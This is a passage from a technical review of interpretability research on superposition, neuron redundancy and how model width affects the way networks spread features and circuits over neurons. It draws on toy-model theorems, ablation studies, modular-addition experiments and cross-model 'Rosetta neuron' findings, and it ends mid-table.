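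Nobody knows where language models fall, because nobody knows how many features they have. If there were a million features with 200 present at a time, the formula would give a critical width of about 1,700, again up to a constant factor. A model of width 1,000 might then still leave out features that a model of width 4,000 represents.

Guo and colleagues also varied how often each feature occurred. Networks represented the rarest features last and gave frequent ones more than an equal share of the dimensions. This partly supports the argument from spare capacity, since the features of a common task should be among the first to receive that capacity. But a more-than-equal share could still be far less than a whole dimension per feature.

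### Computing with shared neurons

The toy models above store features and read them back, but a language model also has to compute new ones. It might combine "this token is a name" with "this token has occurred before" to get "this name is a repeat". If both inputs are either 0 or 1, one neuron can do this:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

The logical AND of two features is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Giving every pair of features its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

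Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, constructed a layer that computes all the pairs with far fewer neurons. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and fires if at least two of them are present. Averaging the neurons that receive both features of a given pair shows whether that pair is present.

Suppose 40 neurons receive both "name" and "occurred before", and 2 of them also receive "French". If a name is repeated, all 40 fire and their average is 1. If the name is new but the text is French, only those 2 fire, which gives a false reading of 0.05. A single neuron that received all three features would give a false reading of 1. The layer therefore has to spread each computation over many neurons, because averaging keeps the interference small.

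In this construction, each feature connects to each neuron with probability $(\log n)^2/\sqrt{m}$, so the expected number of neurons that receive both features of a pair is $(\log n)^4$ at any width. The expected number that also receive a particular third feature falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$. If the width quadruples and the features stay the same, each pair uses the same number of neurons, but those neurons make up a quarter of their previous share of the layer, and half as many of them misfire. Each neuron also receives half as many features. As the network widens, the mechanism becomes more dedicated but remains spread over a group of neurons.

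Hänni and colleagues prove that such layers exist if few features are present at once and there are enough features in total. The required width is then proportional to $(\log n)^8/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed, or roughly to $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon^2$ if the inputs are themselves in superposition. These results apply to very large $n$. Shi and colleagues calculate that $(\log_2 n)^8$ is about 25 billion for a million features, so the theorem gives little information about layers of realistic size.

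### Many small circuits in one network

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extend the idea from pairs of features to whole circuits. They combine many small neural networks, each with its own task, into one large network that has fewer neurons than the small ones have in total. They copy each neuron of a small network onto several neurons of the large one, each of which also serves other small networks. When two tasks run at once, some of the shared neurons receive conflicting inputs and misfire. The large network recovers the right value by averaging the copies, most of which are still correct.

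Part of the original mathematics was wrong, because noise builds up from layer to layer faster than Bushnaq and Mendel had calculated. *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects this with an arrangement in which copies of neurons from two different circuits never share more than one neuron of the large network. The noise comes mainly from active circuits leaking into inactive ones, which pass it back in the next layer. For $T$ circuits of width $d$ in a network of width $m$, with $z$ circuits active at once, the typical error is proportional to

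$$\sqrt{zT}\,\frac{d}{m}$$

so the number of circuits that fit grows roughly as $m^2/(z d^2)$. A network four times as wide has room for about 16 times as many circuits. If there are that many useful circuits to learn, each neuron of the wider network will serve more circuits than before.

Even with a fixed set of circuits, extra width need not make neurons more dedicated. The design favours as many copies as possible, because extra copies protect against the worst errors. If each circuit neuron has $S$ copies, the rule about sharing requires

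$$S(S-1) \le \frac{(m/d)(m/d-1)}{T}$$

For 600 circuits of width 10, this allows at most 4 copies at a width of 1,000 and 16 at a width of 4,000. With the maximum number of copies, the wider network's typical error is a quarter of the narrower one's, but each circuit uses 160 neurons instead of 40. In both networks, each circuit uses 4% of the neurons and each neuron serves 24 circuits. If the wider network kept only 4 copies, each neuron would serve 6 circuits. The theory permits both designs and doesn't predict which one training would produce.

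In a test with hand-coded weights in *Rotations in Superposition*, the corrected framework worked when $T(d/m)^2$ was below about 0.004, where $T$ is the number of circuits, $d$ is the width of each circuit and $m$ is the width of the network. For circuits of width 10, a network of width 1,000 could then hold about 40 circuits, which would need only 400 neurons without sharing. A network of width 4,000 could hold about 640, which would need 6,400 neurons without sharing. If the threshold holds more generally, sharing neurons between circuits saves space only when the network is more than about 250 times as wide as each circuit. Wider models would then have more reason than narrow ones to keep their circuits in superposition.

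### How much a layer can compute

The number of features a network can compute is also limited. Adler and Shavit (2024) derive this limit by counting in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. For example, suppose a network receives 1,000 features and has to output them in a different order. There are 1,000! possible orders, and each requires different weights, so specifying the weights takes about 8,500 bits. A layer of $m$ neurons that reads from another $m$ neurons has $m^2$ weights, so at one bit per weight, the layer needs at least 93 neurons.

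In general, computing $n$ features takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{n\log n}$ neurons if the number of layers and the bits per weight are fixed. A network of width $m$ can therefore compute at most about $m^2/\log m$ features, although it can store exponentially many. Increasing the width from 1,000 to 4,000 raises this limit by a factor of about 13. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit, using about $\sqrt{n}\log n$ neurons to compute chosen pairs of features without error. Where each input feature affects only a few outputs, these networks assign each pair a small random group of neurons, which overlaps with other pairs' groups, and send both features to that group. They report that later work found the same pattern in small trained networks.

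Both results are theorems about simplified tasks in which each feature is either present or absent. The network that the construction requires grows exponentially with the number of features present at once. Shi and colleagues point out that the lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in a large family, so a network that performs only one of them may need fewer neurons. The bound also does not require a network to share neurons. It allows the number of computed features to grow faster than the number of neurons, in which case a wider network would compute more features per neuron.

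### Whether trained networks compute in superposition

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but researchers have disagreed about whether training finds them. The dispute began with a toy model by Braun and colleagues, in which 50 neurons had to compute the ReLU of 100 separate inputs. The network had a lower loss than one that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the other 50, and this seemed to be evidence of computation in superposition.

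Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The network's residual connection leaked each input slightly into the outputs for the others, and the neurons reduced the training loss by correcting this leakage. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the leakage from the training targets. A network trained with the leakage also lost its advantage as soon as training continued without it.

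In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, a co-author of the study by Bhagat and colleagues, then removed the residual connection and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, the network again learned half the functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Suppose a network can either compute one function perfectly and have an error of 1 on another, or share a neuron between them and have an error of 0.8 on both. Sharing increases the total squared error from 1 to 1.28 but reduces the total fourth power from 1 to 0.82.

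In the trained network, each function used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. When the researchers moved one input's pattern of activity onto another input's neurons, the strongest output was always the one belonging to those neurons. The network's fourth-power loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half the functions. These results are good evidence that the network computes in superposition. Its mechanism resembles the sparse random groups of Hänni and colleagues.

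Borobia and colleagues found a similar effect of the loss in 400 small networks with widths of up to 400. When the loss used the fourth power of the error, interference stayed within about 0.02% of the theoretical minimum, while with squared error it was 19 to 32 times the minimum. But the absolute-value networks of Elhage and colleagues used squared error and still shared neurons when features were rare, perhaps because a ReLU on their outputs could remove some of the interference. Language models train on a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next token, so neither result is conclusive for them.

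The idea that language models compute as the constructions do is still a conjecture. Bushnaq and Mendel caution that real networks probably don't work exactly like their construction, and that nobody knows whether real data is sparse in the way the theory requires. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies dense circuits in a toy model of the pairs task, notes that the constructions also generally keep interference low by setting most weights to zero.

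Finding a computed feature in a model's activity would also not prove that the model uses it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights allows all pairs of features to be read with little error. A researcher could therefore read "this name is a repeat" from a layer that never learned to compute it, and would have to intervene on the neurons to test whether the model uses it.

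One co-author of *Circuits in Superposition 2* expects that any network that computes in superposition over several layers will use only a small fraction of its neurons for each circuit, because every connection that carries a signal also carries noise. In unfinished experiments with one-layer networks, circuits used few neurons only after the co-author added noise to the inputs to imitate earlier layers. If language models behave the same way, ablation could find a circuit that uses a small share of a large model's neurons, even though most neurons in that circuit also serve other circuits.

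## Why training may spread one task over many units

In theory, a wide network could perform a task with a few neurons or with many copies of them. Training lowers the loss and usually also keeps the weights small, but neither pressure does much to concentrate the task in a few neurons.

### Copies that cost nothing

Take a ReLU neuron with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weights $v$. For an input $x$, it adds $v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$ to the next layer. Now replace it with $k$ copies and divide all their weights by $\sqrt k$. Halving the input to a ReLU halves its output, so each copy contributes $1/k$ of the original amount, and the total is unchanged:

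$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{v}{\sqrt k}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{w\cdot x}{\sqrt k}\right)=v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$$

The total squared weight doesn't change either:

$$k\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{k}+\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{k}\right)=\lVert w\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2$$

The table compares a neuron that has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 2, with four copies whose weights all equal 1. In plain gradient descent, weight decay has the same effect as a penalty on the sum of squared weights. This sum is the same in both cases, so weight decay favours neither. Other penalties would favour one or the other.

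| Cost | One neuron | Four copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 8 | 8 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 4 | 8 |
| Number of nonzero weights | 2 | 8 |

Some researchers do train models under a limit on nonzero weights, but ordinary training has no such limit.

The tie also depends on the activation function. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, prove that a network can divide work among equally good neurons without increasing the weight penalty only if the penalty grows with the size of a neuron's weights at the same rate as the neuron's output. ReLU neurons meet this condition, because doubling all of a neuron's weights quadruples both its output and the sum of its squared weights. If the neuron squares its input instead, doubling its weights multiplies its output by eight. Eight copies with weights half as large then give the original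 output with twice the total squared weights, so weight decay favours the single neuron. Many current language models use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums of the input, and roughly the same arithmetic applies to them. The tie is therefore exact for ReLU networks but only a rough guide to language models.

An exact tie means that weight decay will not merge several neurons that happen to start learning the same thing. Even then, training may not produce such copies.

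### Two limits of very wide networks

How far each neuron moves during training depends on how the network scales its neurons' outputs. Consider a network with $m$ neurons and a scaling factor $s$:

$$f(x)=s\sum_{i=1}^{m}v_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x)$$

Assume that the starting weights are random and of ordinary size, and that training has to change the output by about 1. If the network multiplies the sum of its $m$ neurons' contributions by $s=1/\sqrt m$, each contribution needs to change by only about $1/\sqrt m$, because $m$ such changes, each scaled by $1/\sqrt m$, add up to 1. That is about 10% of a neuron's ordinary activity with 100 neurons and 1% with 10,000. In the limit of infinite width, called the lazy limit, the neurons keep their initial random features and training only adjusts how the network combines them, so the task is spread over every neuron.

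If $s=1/m$, the neurons have to change by about 1 on average at any width. They can then turn towards particular features and specialise, even in the infinite-width limit, which for this $s$ is called the feature-learning limit.

Researchers generally think the feature-learning limit is closer to practice. In the lazy limit, training a network on one set of images would not improve its features for another, yet developers routinely reuse trained networks this way with good results. A single training run can also move from one regime to the other. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that describe grokking as such a move. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule.

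A network can learn a feature and still spread it widely, for example if a thousand neurons all specialise in detecting repeated names.

### Removing parts of wider image classifiers

The main experiments on width and redundancy date from 2021 to 2024 and used image classifiers, most of them far smaller than current language models. In *Frivolous Units* (2021), Casper, Boix and colleagues trained classifiers at a quarter to four times their usual width. They measured how many units they could remove at random before more than 20% of the test images received a different label. They also counted redundant units, whose activity can be calculated from other units in the same layer to within a small error.

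On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each doubling of the width multiplied the number of removable units by 3.15 to 3.86, depending on the architecture, and the number of redundant units by 1.79 to 2.20. The number of units that a network could not spare also grew but less than doubled, so wider networks needed more units but usually a smaller share of their total.

In one architecture trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the size of the starting weights affected which kind of spare unit appeared. Small starting weights led to more removable units, and large ones led to more redundant units. Accuracy did not fall as the network got wider in either case, so neither arrangement was necessary for good performance.

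A redundant unit can't always be removed safely. Casper and colleagues construct an example in which two identical units have outgoing weights that nearly cancel. For instance, a unit with an outgoing weight of 1 could be replaced by two copies with weights of 5.5 and −4.5. Together the copies have the same effect as the original, but removing either one changes the output drastically. Both would therefore appear essential in an ablation, even though a single unit could replace them. Weight decay would discourage this arrangement because the squared outgoing weights add up to 50.5 instead of 1.

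A unit can contribute to a task even if removing it doesn't hurt performance. Suppose four of a network's 100 units perform a task, and a researcher removes 30 units at random. All four survive 23% of the time. If all 100 units contribute equally instead, about 70% of the signal remains, which may well be enough for the correct label to keep the highest score. The growth in removable units could therefore mean that wider networks leave more units unused, or that they spread the same task over more of them.

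Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, removed individual weights instead of whole units. They trained networks at 0.1 to 5 times their usual width, then deleted the smallest weights in each layer, 2% at a time and without retraining, until accuracy fell by 5%. The table shows the average share of weights left at that point for two architectures. The counts are these shares multiplied by the number of weights in each network.

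| Width | Fully connected: share | Fully connected: count | Residual: share | Residual: count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1× | 70.6% | 17,000 | 55.0% | 15,000 |
| 0.5× | 50.7% | 64,000 | 53.1% | 118,000 |
| 1× | 43.3% | 115,000 | 53.1% | 235,000 |
| 2× | 39.0% | 231,000 | 54.4% | 482,000 |
| 5× | 32.2% | 622,000 | not trained | not trained |

Schoots and colleagues conclude that the proportion of weights that can be removed barely changes with width. That fits the residual networks well, but in the fully connected ones the share of weights needed fell by more than half. The number of weights needed rose steeply in both. If the widest fully connected network had needed only as many weights as the one of normal width, it could have kept just 6% of its weights. It could also have used a narrow network's solution and set all its other weights to zero, but training did not find such a solution.

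These counts probably overstate how many weights the networks needed. Schoots and colleagues used no weight decay, so nothing pushed unneeded weights towards zero, and they acknowledge that deleting the smallest weights is unlikely to find the smallest working subnetwork. They also consider whether wider networks use the extra weights to give each neuron a single meaning, which would make the higher counts a sign of cleaner neurons, but their evidence was too mixed to tell.

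A third experiment tested whether the information for a task is concentrated in particular neurons. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) used ResNet50, a network trained on ImageNet, whose last hidden layer has 2,048 neurons. They picked 20% of these neurons at random and trained a linear classifier on them to sort the CIFAR-10 images. It came within 5% of the accuracy of a classifier trained on the whole layer, and different random picks did about equally well.

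The amount of redundancy depended on the task. The researchers could keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy after discarding 90% of the neurons for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but only 20% for telling apart 102 kinds of flower. Redundancy also depended on width, and it gradually disappeared as they trained versions of the network with narrower final layers, down to 8 neurons. In the narrowest version, the classifier needed about 90% of the layer.

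Nanda and colleagues trained a new classifier for each subset, so their result shows that the information is available in many places, not that the original network would still work with a fifth of its neurons. Once a random subset was large enough, it did about as well as an equal number of principal components, the directions in which the layer's activity varies most. This could happen even if the neurons are not copies of each other, for example if each one mixes many features.

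### Stretching a computation over more layers

A larger model can also spread a task over its extra layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared two models from the open Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they fitted a linear map that predicts the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. If the larger model's extra layers computed something new, their contents should be hard to predict from any layer of the smaller model.

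Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the stream halfway through the larger model was easiest to predict from the stream halfway through the smaller one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is more like a stretched version of the smaller one, computing in smaller steps, than a model that performs entirely new computations.

Related evidence comes from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on what the following layers computed, even though layers in the second half mattered as much for the final prediction as earlier ones. The late layers seem to make separate small adjustments to the prediction instead of building on one another. The model did not rely more on its later layers for questions that required more steps of reasoning.

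If models spread the Mary-and-John task over more layers in the same way, several layers might help mark the repeated name. Ablation would then reveal more heads, each with a smaller effect. But Csordás and colleagues did not trace individual circuits across the two models, and their measure could easily miss a new circuit, because the prediction error covers the whole residual stream and a few heads performing an additional step would hardly change it. The larger Qwen model is also wider, so the effect of depth is hard to isolate.

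Training does not always cause stretching. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, and these did use more layers for the later steps of a calculation. The stretching in large language models may therefore come partly from their training on general text.

### Modular addition at different widths

Modular addition is a useful test case because researchers know in detail how small networks perform it. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and must output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. Clocks add hours this way with $p=12$, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

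Trained networks usually represent the numbers as points on circles. Each circle has a frequency $k$, which determines how far apart consecutive numbers lie: adding 1 moves a point by $k/p$ of a full turn. For each possible answer $c$, a circle of frequency $k$ can supply the score

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

On a single circle, the correct answer scores 1, but some wrong answers score nearly as high. With $p=59$ and $k=1$, an answer too high by one scores 0.994. Other frequencies place different wrong answers close to the correct one, so adding the scores from several circles separates the correct answer from the rest. If a network gives equal weight to all 29 possible frequencies for $p=59$, the correct answer scores 29 and every wrong answer scores −0.5.

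Spreading the task over frequencies therefore improves the result, while exact copies of a neuron make no difference. Morwani and colleagues prove that this benefit determines the best solution for networks with one hidden layer of squaring neurons. The best solution is the one with the largest margin, the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong one, for a given overall size of the weights. If the network has at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, or 232 for $p=59$, every neuron in that solution has a single frequency and every frequency has at least one neuron. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the result to sums of more than two numbers. For four numbers and $p=47$, the threshold is 2,944 neurons, and a trained network of that width covered all 23 frequencies almost evenly.

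Training can come close to the ideal solution the theorem describes. He and colleagues trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons on $p=23$, which has 11 possible frequencies. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, and together they covered all 11, with an average of about 47 neurons per frequency. The neurons' weights were also nearly equal in size, so no neuron dominated.

Random starting weights help explain this spread. Each neuron begins with a random mixture of all the frequencies, which compete during training. The winner tends to be the frequency that starts out strongest and has the best-matched incoming and outgoing weights. He and colleagues show that when the starting weights are small, this competition runs separately in each neuron at first, so several neurons can end up with the same frequency. If each of 20 neurons were equally likely to end up with any of 11 frequencies,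 independently of the others, an average of 1.6 frequencies would have no neuron. With 512 neurons, a missing frequency would be extremely unlikely.

Neurons with the same frequency differ in phase, which is the position of a neuron's peak on the circle. Each neuron adds errors to the scores along with the correct signal, and the errors depend on its phase. The phases are spread evenly, so most of the errors cancel when the network adds the neurons up. Two false peaks remain, at the remainders of $2a$ and $2b$, but they are only about half as high as the correct one. He and colleagues also compared different arrangements of a fixed number of neurons, and using all frequencies with evenly spread phases gave the largest gap between the scores of right and wrong answers.

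McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that networks with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number used about $p/2$ frequencies. Adding capacity, through either a second hidden layer or a learned embedding (a list of values that represents each number), reduced the count to a handful. They prove that a number of frequencies proportional to $\log p$ is enough for a good margin, but they don't know why training switches to the smaller set.

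In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that more frequencies survived training when they widened the embedding from 16 to 128 values per number. In their ablations, three frequencies were enough to bring the loss close to zero. Each frequency forms a circle that takes up two dimensions, so even the narrowest embedding had room for eight. The researchers describe the extra circles as redundancy that may make the network more robust but harder to interpret.

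But some of these circles are useful. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied a network that averages the two numbers' positions on a circle and computes the answer from the direction of the midpoint. This method, which they call the pizza algorithm, fails when the two points are opposite each other, because the midpoint is then at the centre of the circle and has no direction. Each circle fails for different pairs of numbers. The network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three.

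Width can change which algorithm a network learns. The clock algorithm, the alternative to the pizza algorithm, uses attention to add the two angles directly. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with widths from 32 to 512 and adjusted how much each could use attention. Wider transformers needed more attention before they learned the clock algorithm. Comparing the number of units in a narrow and a wide model might therefore mean comparing two different algorithms. McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of one more abstract algorithm, but the units still do different things in each.

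The training method can also affect how widely a network spreads a task. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares two learning rules on modular addition with $p=31$. Both produced networks that rely on a small set of frequencies, but one rule spread that reliance over more frequencies.

### Many neurons, each with one meaning

A wide network may use more neurons for modular addition, but each neuron can become cleaner. McCracken and colleagues found that neurons in narrow networks often had a weaker second frequency alongside their main one. As they widened the networks, these second frequencies became less common, and a single wave described each neuron's activity more accurately. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also finds one frequency per neuron, with frequencies spread almost evenly across neurons, in a more general version of the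 task. In networks close to the lazy limit, each neuron should instead keep most of its random starting mixture of frequencies.

Redundancy is therefore not the same as polysemanticity. The copying symmetry leads to the same conclusion, because dividing a neuron's incoming weights by $\sqrt k$ does not change which inputs activate it. If a neuron responds only to repeated names, so will a hundred copies of it, and copies of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars will be just as polysemantic as the original.

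It can still be hard to recognise that a neuron has a single meaning. In a network that adds numbers with $p=66$, a neuron with frequency 11 responds equally to all numbers that leave the same remainder after division by 6. With $p=67$, the numbers don't group exactly, and the neuron responds with varying strength to a less obvious set of them. A researcher who didn't know about the circles might think the neuron was polysemantic.

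The modular-addition experiments can't show whether redundant neurons are also dedicated to their task, because each network learned only one task.

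## How neurons change as models grow

Ordinary language and vision models learn many features at once, so they can show what happens to neurons when many features compete for them. Nobody has a list of those features, so researchers have to use indirect signs, such as the inputs that activate a neuron most, to judge whether it has a single meaning. Studies that used different signs have reached different conclusions about the effect of model size.

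### Three projects from 2023

Three projects in 2023 compared neurons across model sizes, and each gave a different answer.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" trained probes on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activity whether a feature, such as "this text is French", is present. Each probe was limited to a few neurons, sometimes only one, to see how few were enough. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but features varied. Some gained a neuron of their own as models grew, some split into finer features, and others did not change. If a one-neuron probe for French succeeds, that neuron separates French from other text, but it may respond to other things too. Larger models also give the probe more neurons to choose from, which could partly explain why it needed fewer of them.

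A team at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of what activates each neuron in a smaller model, then measured how well the description predicted the neuron's activity. The descriptions were less accurate for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to describe. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

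In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested how well people could predict what activates individual units in nine image classifiers with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. They picked about 84 units at random from each model. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it most and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it more. With real photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time for all nine models, compared with 50% for guessing. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, and participants did slightly worse on two of the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, the oldest.

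Zimmermann and colleagues gave spare capacity as a reason to expect the opposite, but their study is not a very strong test of that argument. The largest model had only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the models differed in architecture and training data. The researchers also made the task as easy as they could, and accuracy fell sharply when they used images that produced less extreme activations.

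All three projects mainly reported averages. If a small group of neurons became cleaner while the rest stayed the same or became more mixed, a random sample of 84 units could easily miss the change.

### Neurons that recur across models

One way to find such a group is to look for neurons that appear in more than one model. If two separately trained networks each contain a neuron that fires on the same inputs, the neuron probably reflects something in the data rather than an accident of one training run. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) found such neurons in a range of image models and named them Rosetta neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) looked for them in GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights, on the hypothesis that they would be easier to interpret. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent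 Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) then measured how the number of these neurons changes with model size.

The researchers compared models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters and OPT with 6.7 billion. Both models processed the same text, about 10 million tokens. Because the families divide text into tokens differently, the researchers averaged each neuron's activity over stretches of text whose boundaries both models share. They then calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other. A correlation of 1 means two neurons' activity rises and falls together exactly, and 0 means there is no such relationship.

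Two neurons count as a match only if each correlates best with the other. Suppose neuron A in Pythia correlates best with neuron B in OPT, but B correlates better with another Pythia neuron. Then A has no match, even if its correlation with B is high. The rule sets no minimum correlation, so a weakly correlated pair can count if neither neuron correlates better with another.

The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen 2.5 families and had about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons. For vision, the researchers matched image generators with image-recognition models, which had about 80 million to 5 billion parameters and 40,000 to 600,000 neurons. In both cases, the number of Rosetta neurons followed a power law:

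$$|R| = c\,x^{\alpha}$$

Here $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models, and $c$ depends on which families they come from. The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons ($10^{0.6}\approx 4.0$), but their share of all neurons is about 0.4 times as large. From 40,000 neurons to 2 million, the count would grow about tenfold and the share would fall to about a fifth of its original value.

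A larger model offers more candidates for matching, so the number of matches might grow partly by chance. To check this, Dravid and colleagues applied the same procedure to untrained networks and found few matches and no steady increase with size. They also scrambled the positions in one model's record of activity, so that they compared responses to different words. This left only 20 to 100 matches, again with no clear trend. When they also counted pairs that were not each other's single best match, the number of matches rose but the exponent stayed below 1.

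The power law fits the counts closely, although each curve has only three to six points. The image model DINOv3 is an exception, as its count did not grow steadily with size, while that of its predecessor, DINOv2, did. DINOv3's training pushes its intermediate activity to match statistics from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how neurons come to represent features. If so, the growth depends on the training method as well as on size.

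### A selective minority

Dravid and colleagues also tested whether Rosetta neurons are more likely than others to have a single meaning. In language models, they compared the direction of each neuron's output to the residual stream with the direction of every token in the vocabulary, then calculated the kurtosis of the results. Kurtosis is high if a neuron's output lines up strongly with a few tokens and hardly at all with the rest. Average kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta neurons in Pythia, OPT and Qwen 2.5, but stayed low for other neurons.

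For vision models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each neuron most, with maps of where in each image the neuron responded. They asked the model whether one visual feature explained all 20. As models grew, the share of neurons that passed this test rose for Rosetta neurons and fell for the others. Dravid and colleagues call this separation the Neuron Polarization Effect. This effect might help explain why Zimmermann and colleagues saw no improvement, because most randomly chosen units would come from the unselective majority.

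Selection alone can't explain why average selectivity rose among Rosetta neurons and fell among the rest, though it could account for part of the rise. Rosetta neurons make up a smaller share of each larger model, so their average could rise simply because only the most selective neurons still qualify. But the fairly selective neurons that no longer qualified would then raise the average for the rest, and that average fell.

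A bigger problem in applying the result to a fixed task is that the mix of Rosetta neurons changes with model size. In Pythia, the texts that activated them most strongly shifted towards code and mathematics as models grew, even though every model had the same training data. The averages don't track individual features across model sizes, so they could have risen because specialised neurons joined the group, without any change in the neurons for familiar features such as repeated names.

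Some of the specialised neurons are very selective. Dravid and colleagues picked a Rosetta neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model that responded to JavaScript, and used it to sort a collection of functions in six programming languages. They selected the functions that activated it most, stopping when the selection was as large as the collection's JavaScript portion. About 98% of the selection was JavaScript, compared with about 9% for an unmatched neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript and 6% for a random selection. The test used one hand-picked neuron of each kind, so it shows how selective a Rosetta neuron can be but not how selective they usually are.

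Both measures of selectivity have limits. Kurtosis captures only a neuron's direct effect on the next token. A neuron that detects a repeated name and passes the information to later attention heads need not favour any particular token, so it could score near zero despite having a single meaning. GPT-5.4's judgements depend on how broad a concept can be. For example, a neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if "mammal" counts as a concept, but two if each species is counted separately. GPT-5.4 judged fewer neurons to have a single meaning when it saw more images, although the gap between the two groups remained. As a check, the researchers asked it to predict which new images would activate a neuron, and it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They treat both measures as evidence of trends across a population, not as counts of monosemantic neurons.

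### Why a familiar feature should get a cleaner neuron

To explain these trends, Dravid and colleagues use a model in which features compete for neurons. It resembles the capacity rule described earlier, but it concerns how cleanly the best single neuron carries each feature. The features are ranked from the most important, $r=1$, downwards, and importance falls with rank as

$$w_r \propto r^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta>1$$

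A feature's isolation, $s_r$, is the variance the feature causes in its best neuron divided by the variance from everything else, including other features and a fixed amount of noise. At an isolation of 1, the feature accounts for half of the neuron's variance, and at 9 it accounts for 90%. A feature counts as having a Rosetta neuron if its isolation reaches a threshold $\tau$ greater than 1. Two features can't each cause more than half of the same neuron's variance, so each feature that reaches the threshold must have a different neuron.

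The best allocation for a network with $N$ neurons maximises

$$\sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_r s_r\le\kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a poor signal is worth more than perfecting a good one. For a given feature, raising the isolation from 0 to 1 is worth as much as raising it from 1 to 3, or from 3 to 7. The limit on total isolation grows with $N$ because the model assumes that a layer's total activity does too.

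As with capacity, a little more isolation must be equally valuable at the optimum for every feature that has any. The value of a little more is $w_r/(1+s_r)$, so $1+s_r$ must be proportional to $w_r$. If $r_0$ is the rank at which isolation reaches zero, then

$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1 \quad\text{for } r<r_0,$$

and features beyond $r_0$ have no isolation. Adding up the isolation of all the features must give $\kappa N$. In a large network the sum is approximately $r_0^{\beta}/(\beta-1)$, so $r_0^{\beta}$ is proportional to $N$. Substituting this into the formula for $s_r$ gives

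$$1+s_r\approx\frac{(\beta-1)\,\kappa N}{r^{\beta}}$$

For a fixed feature inside the frontier $r_0$, $N$ is the only term on the right that changes, so isolation plus one grows in proportion to the number of neurons. If a small model already has isolated neurons for the features behind a familiar task, the neurons for those features should be cleaner in a larger model.

The frontier moves more slowly because $r_0$ grows only as $N^{1/\beta}$. The number of Rosetta neurons grows at the same rate, so an exponent of 0.6 corresponds to $\beta = 5/3$. The table gives the solution for this $\beta$, with illustrative values of $\kappa=1$ and $\tau=2$.

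| Neurons | Rosetta neurons | Share | Isolation of feature 100 | Isolation of feature 500 | Isolation of feature 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 105 | 1.05% | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
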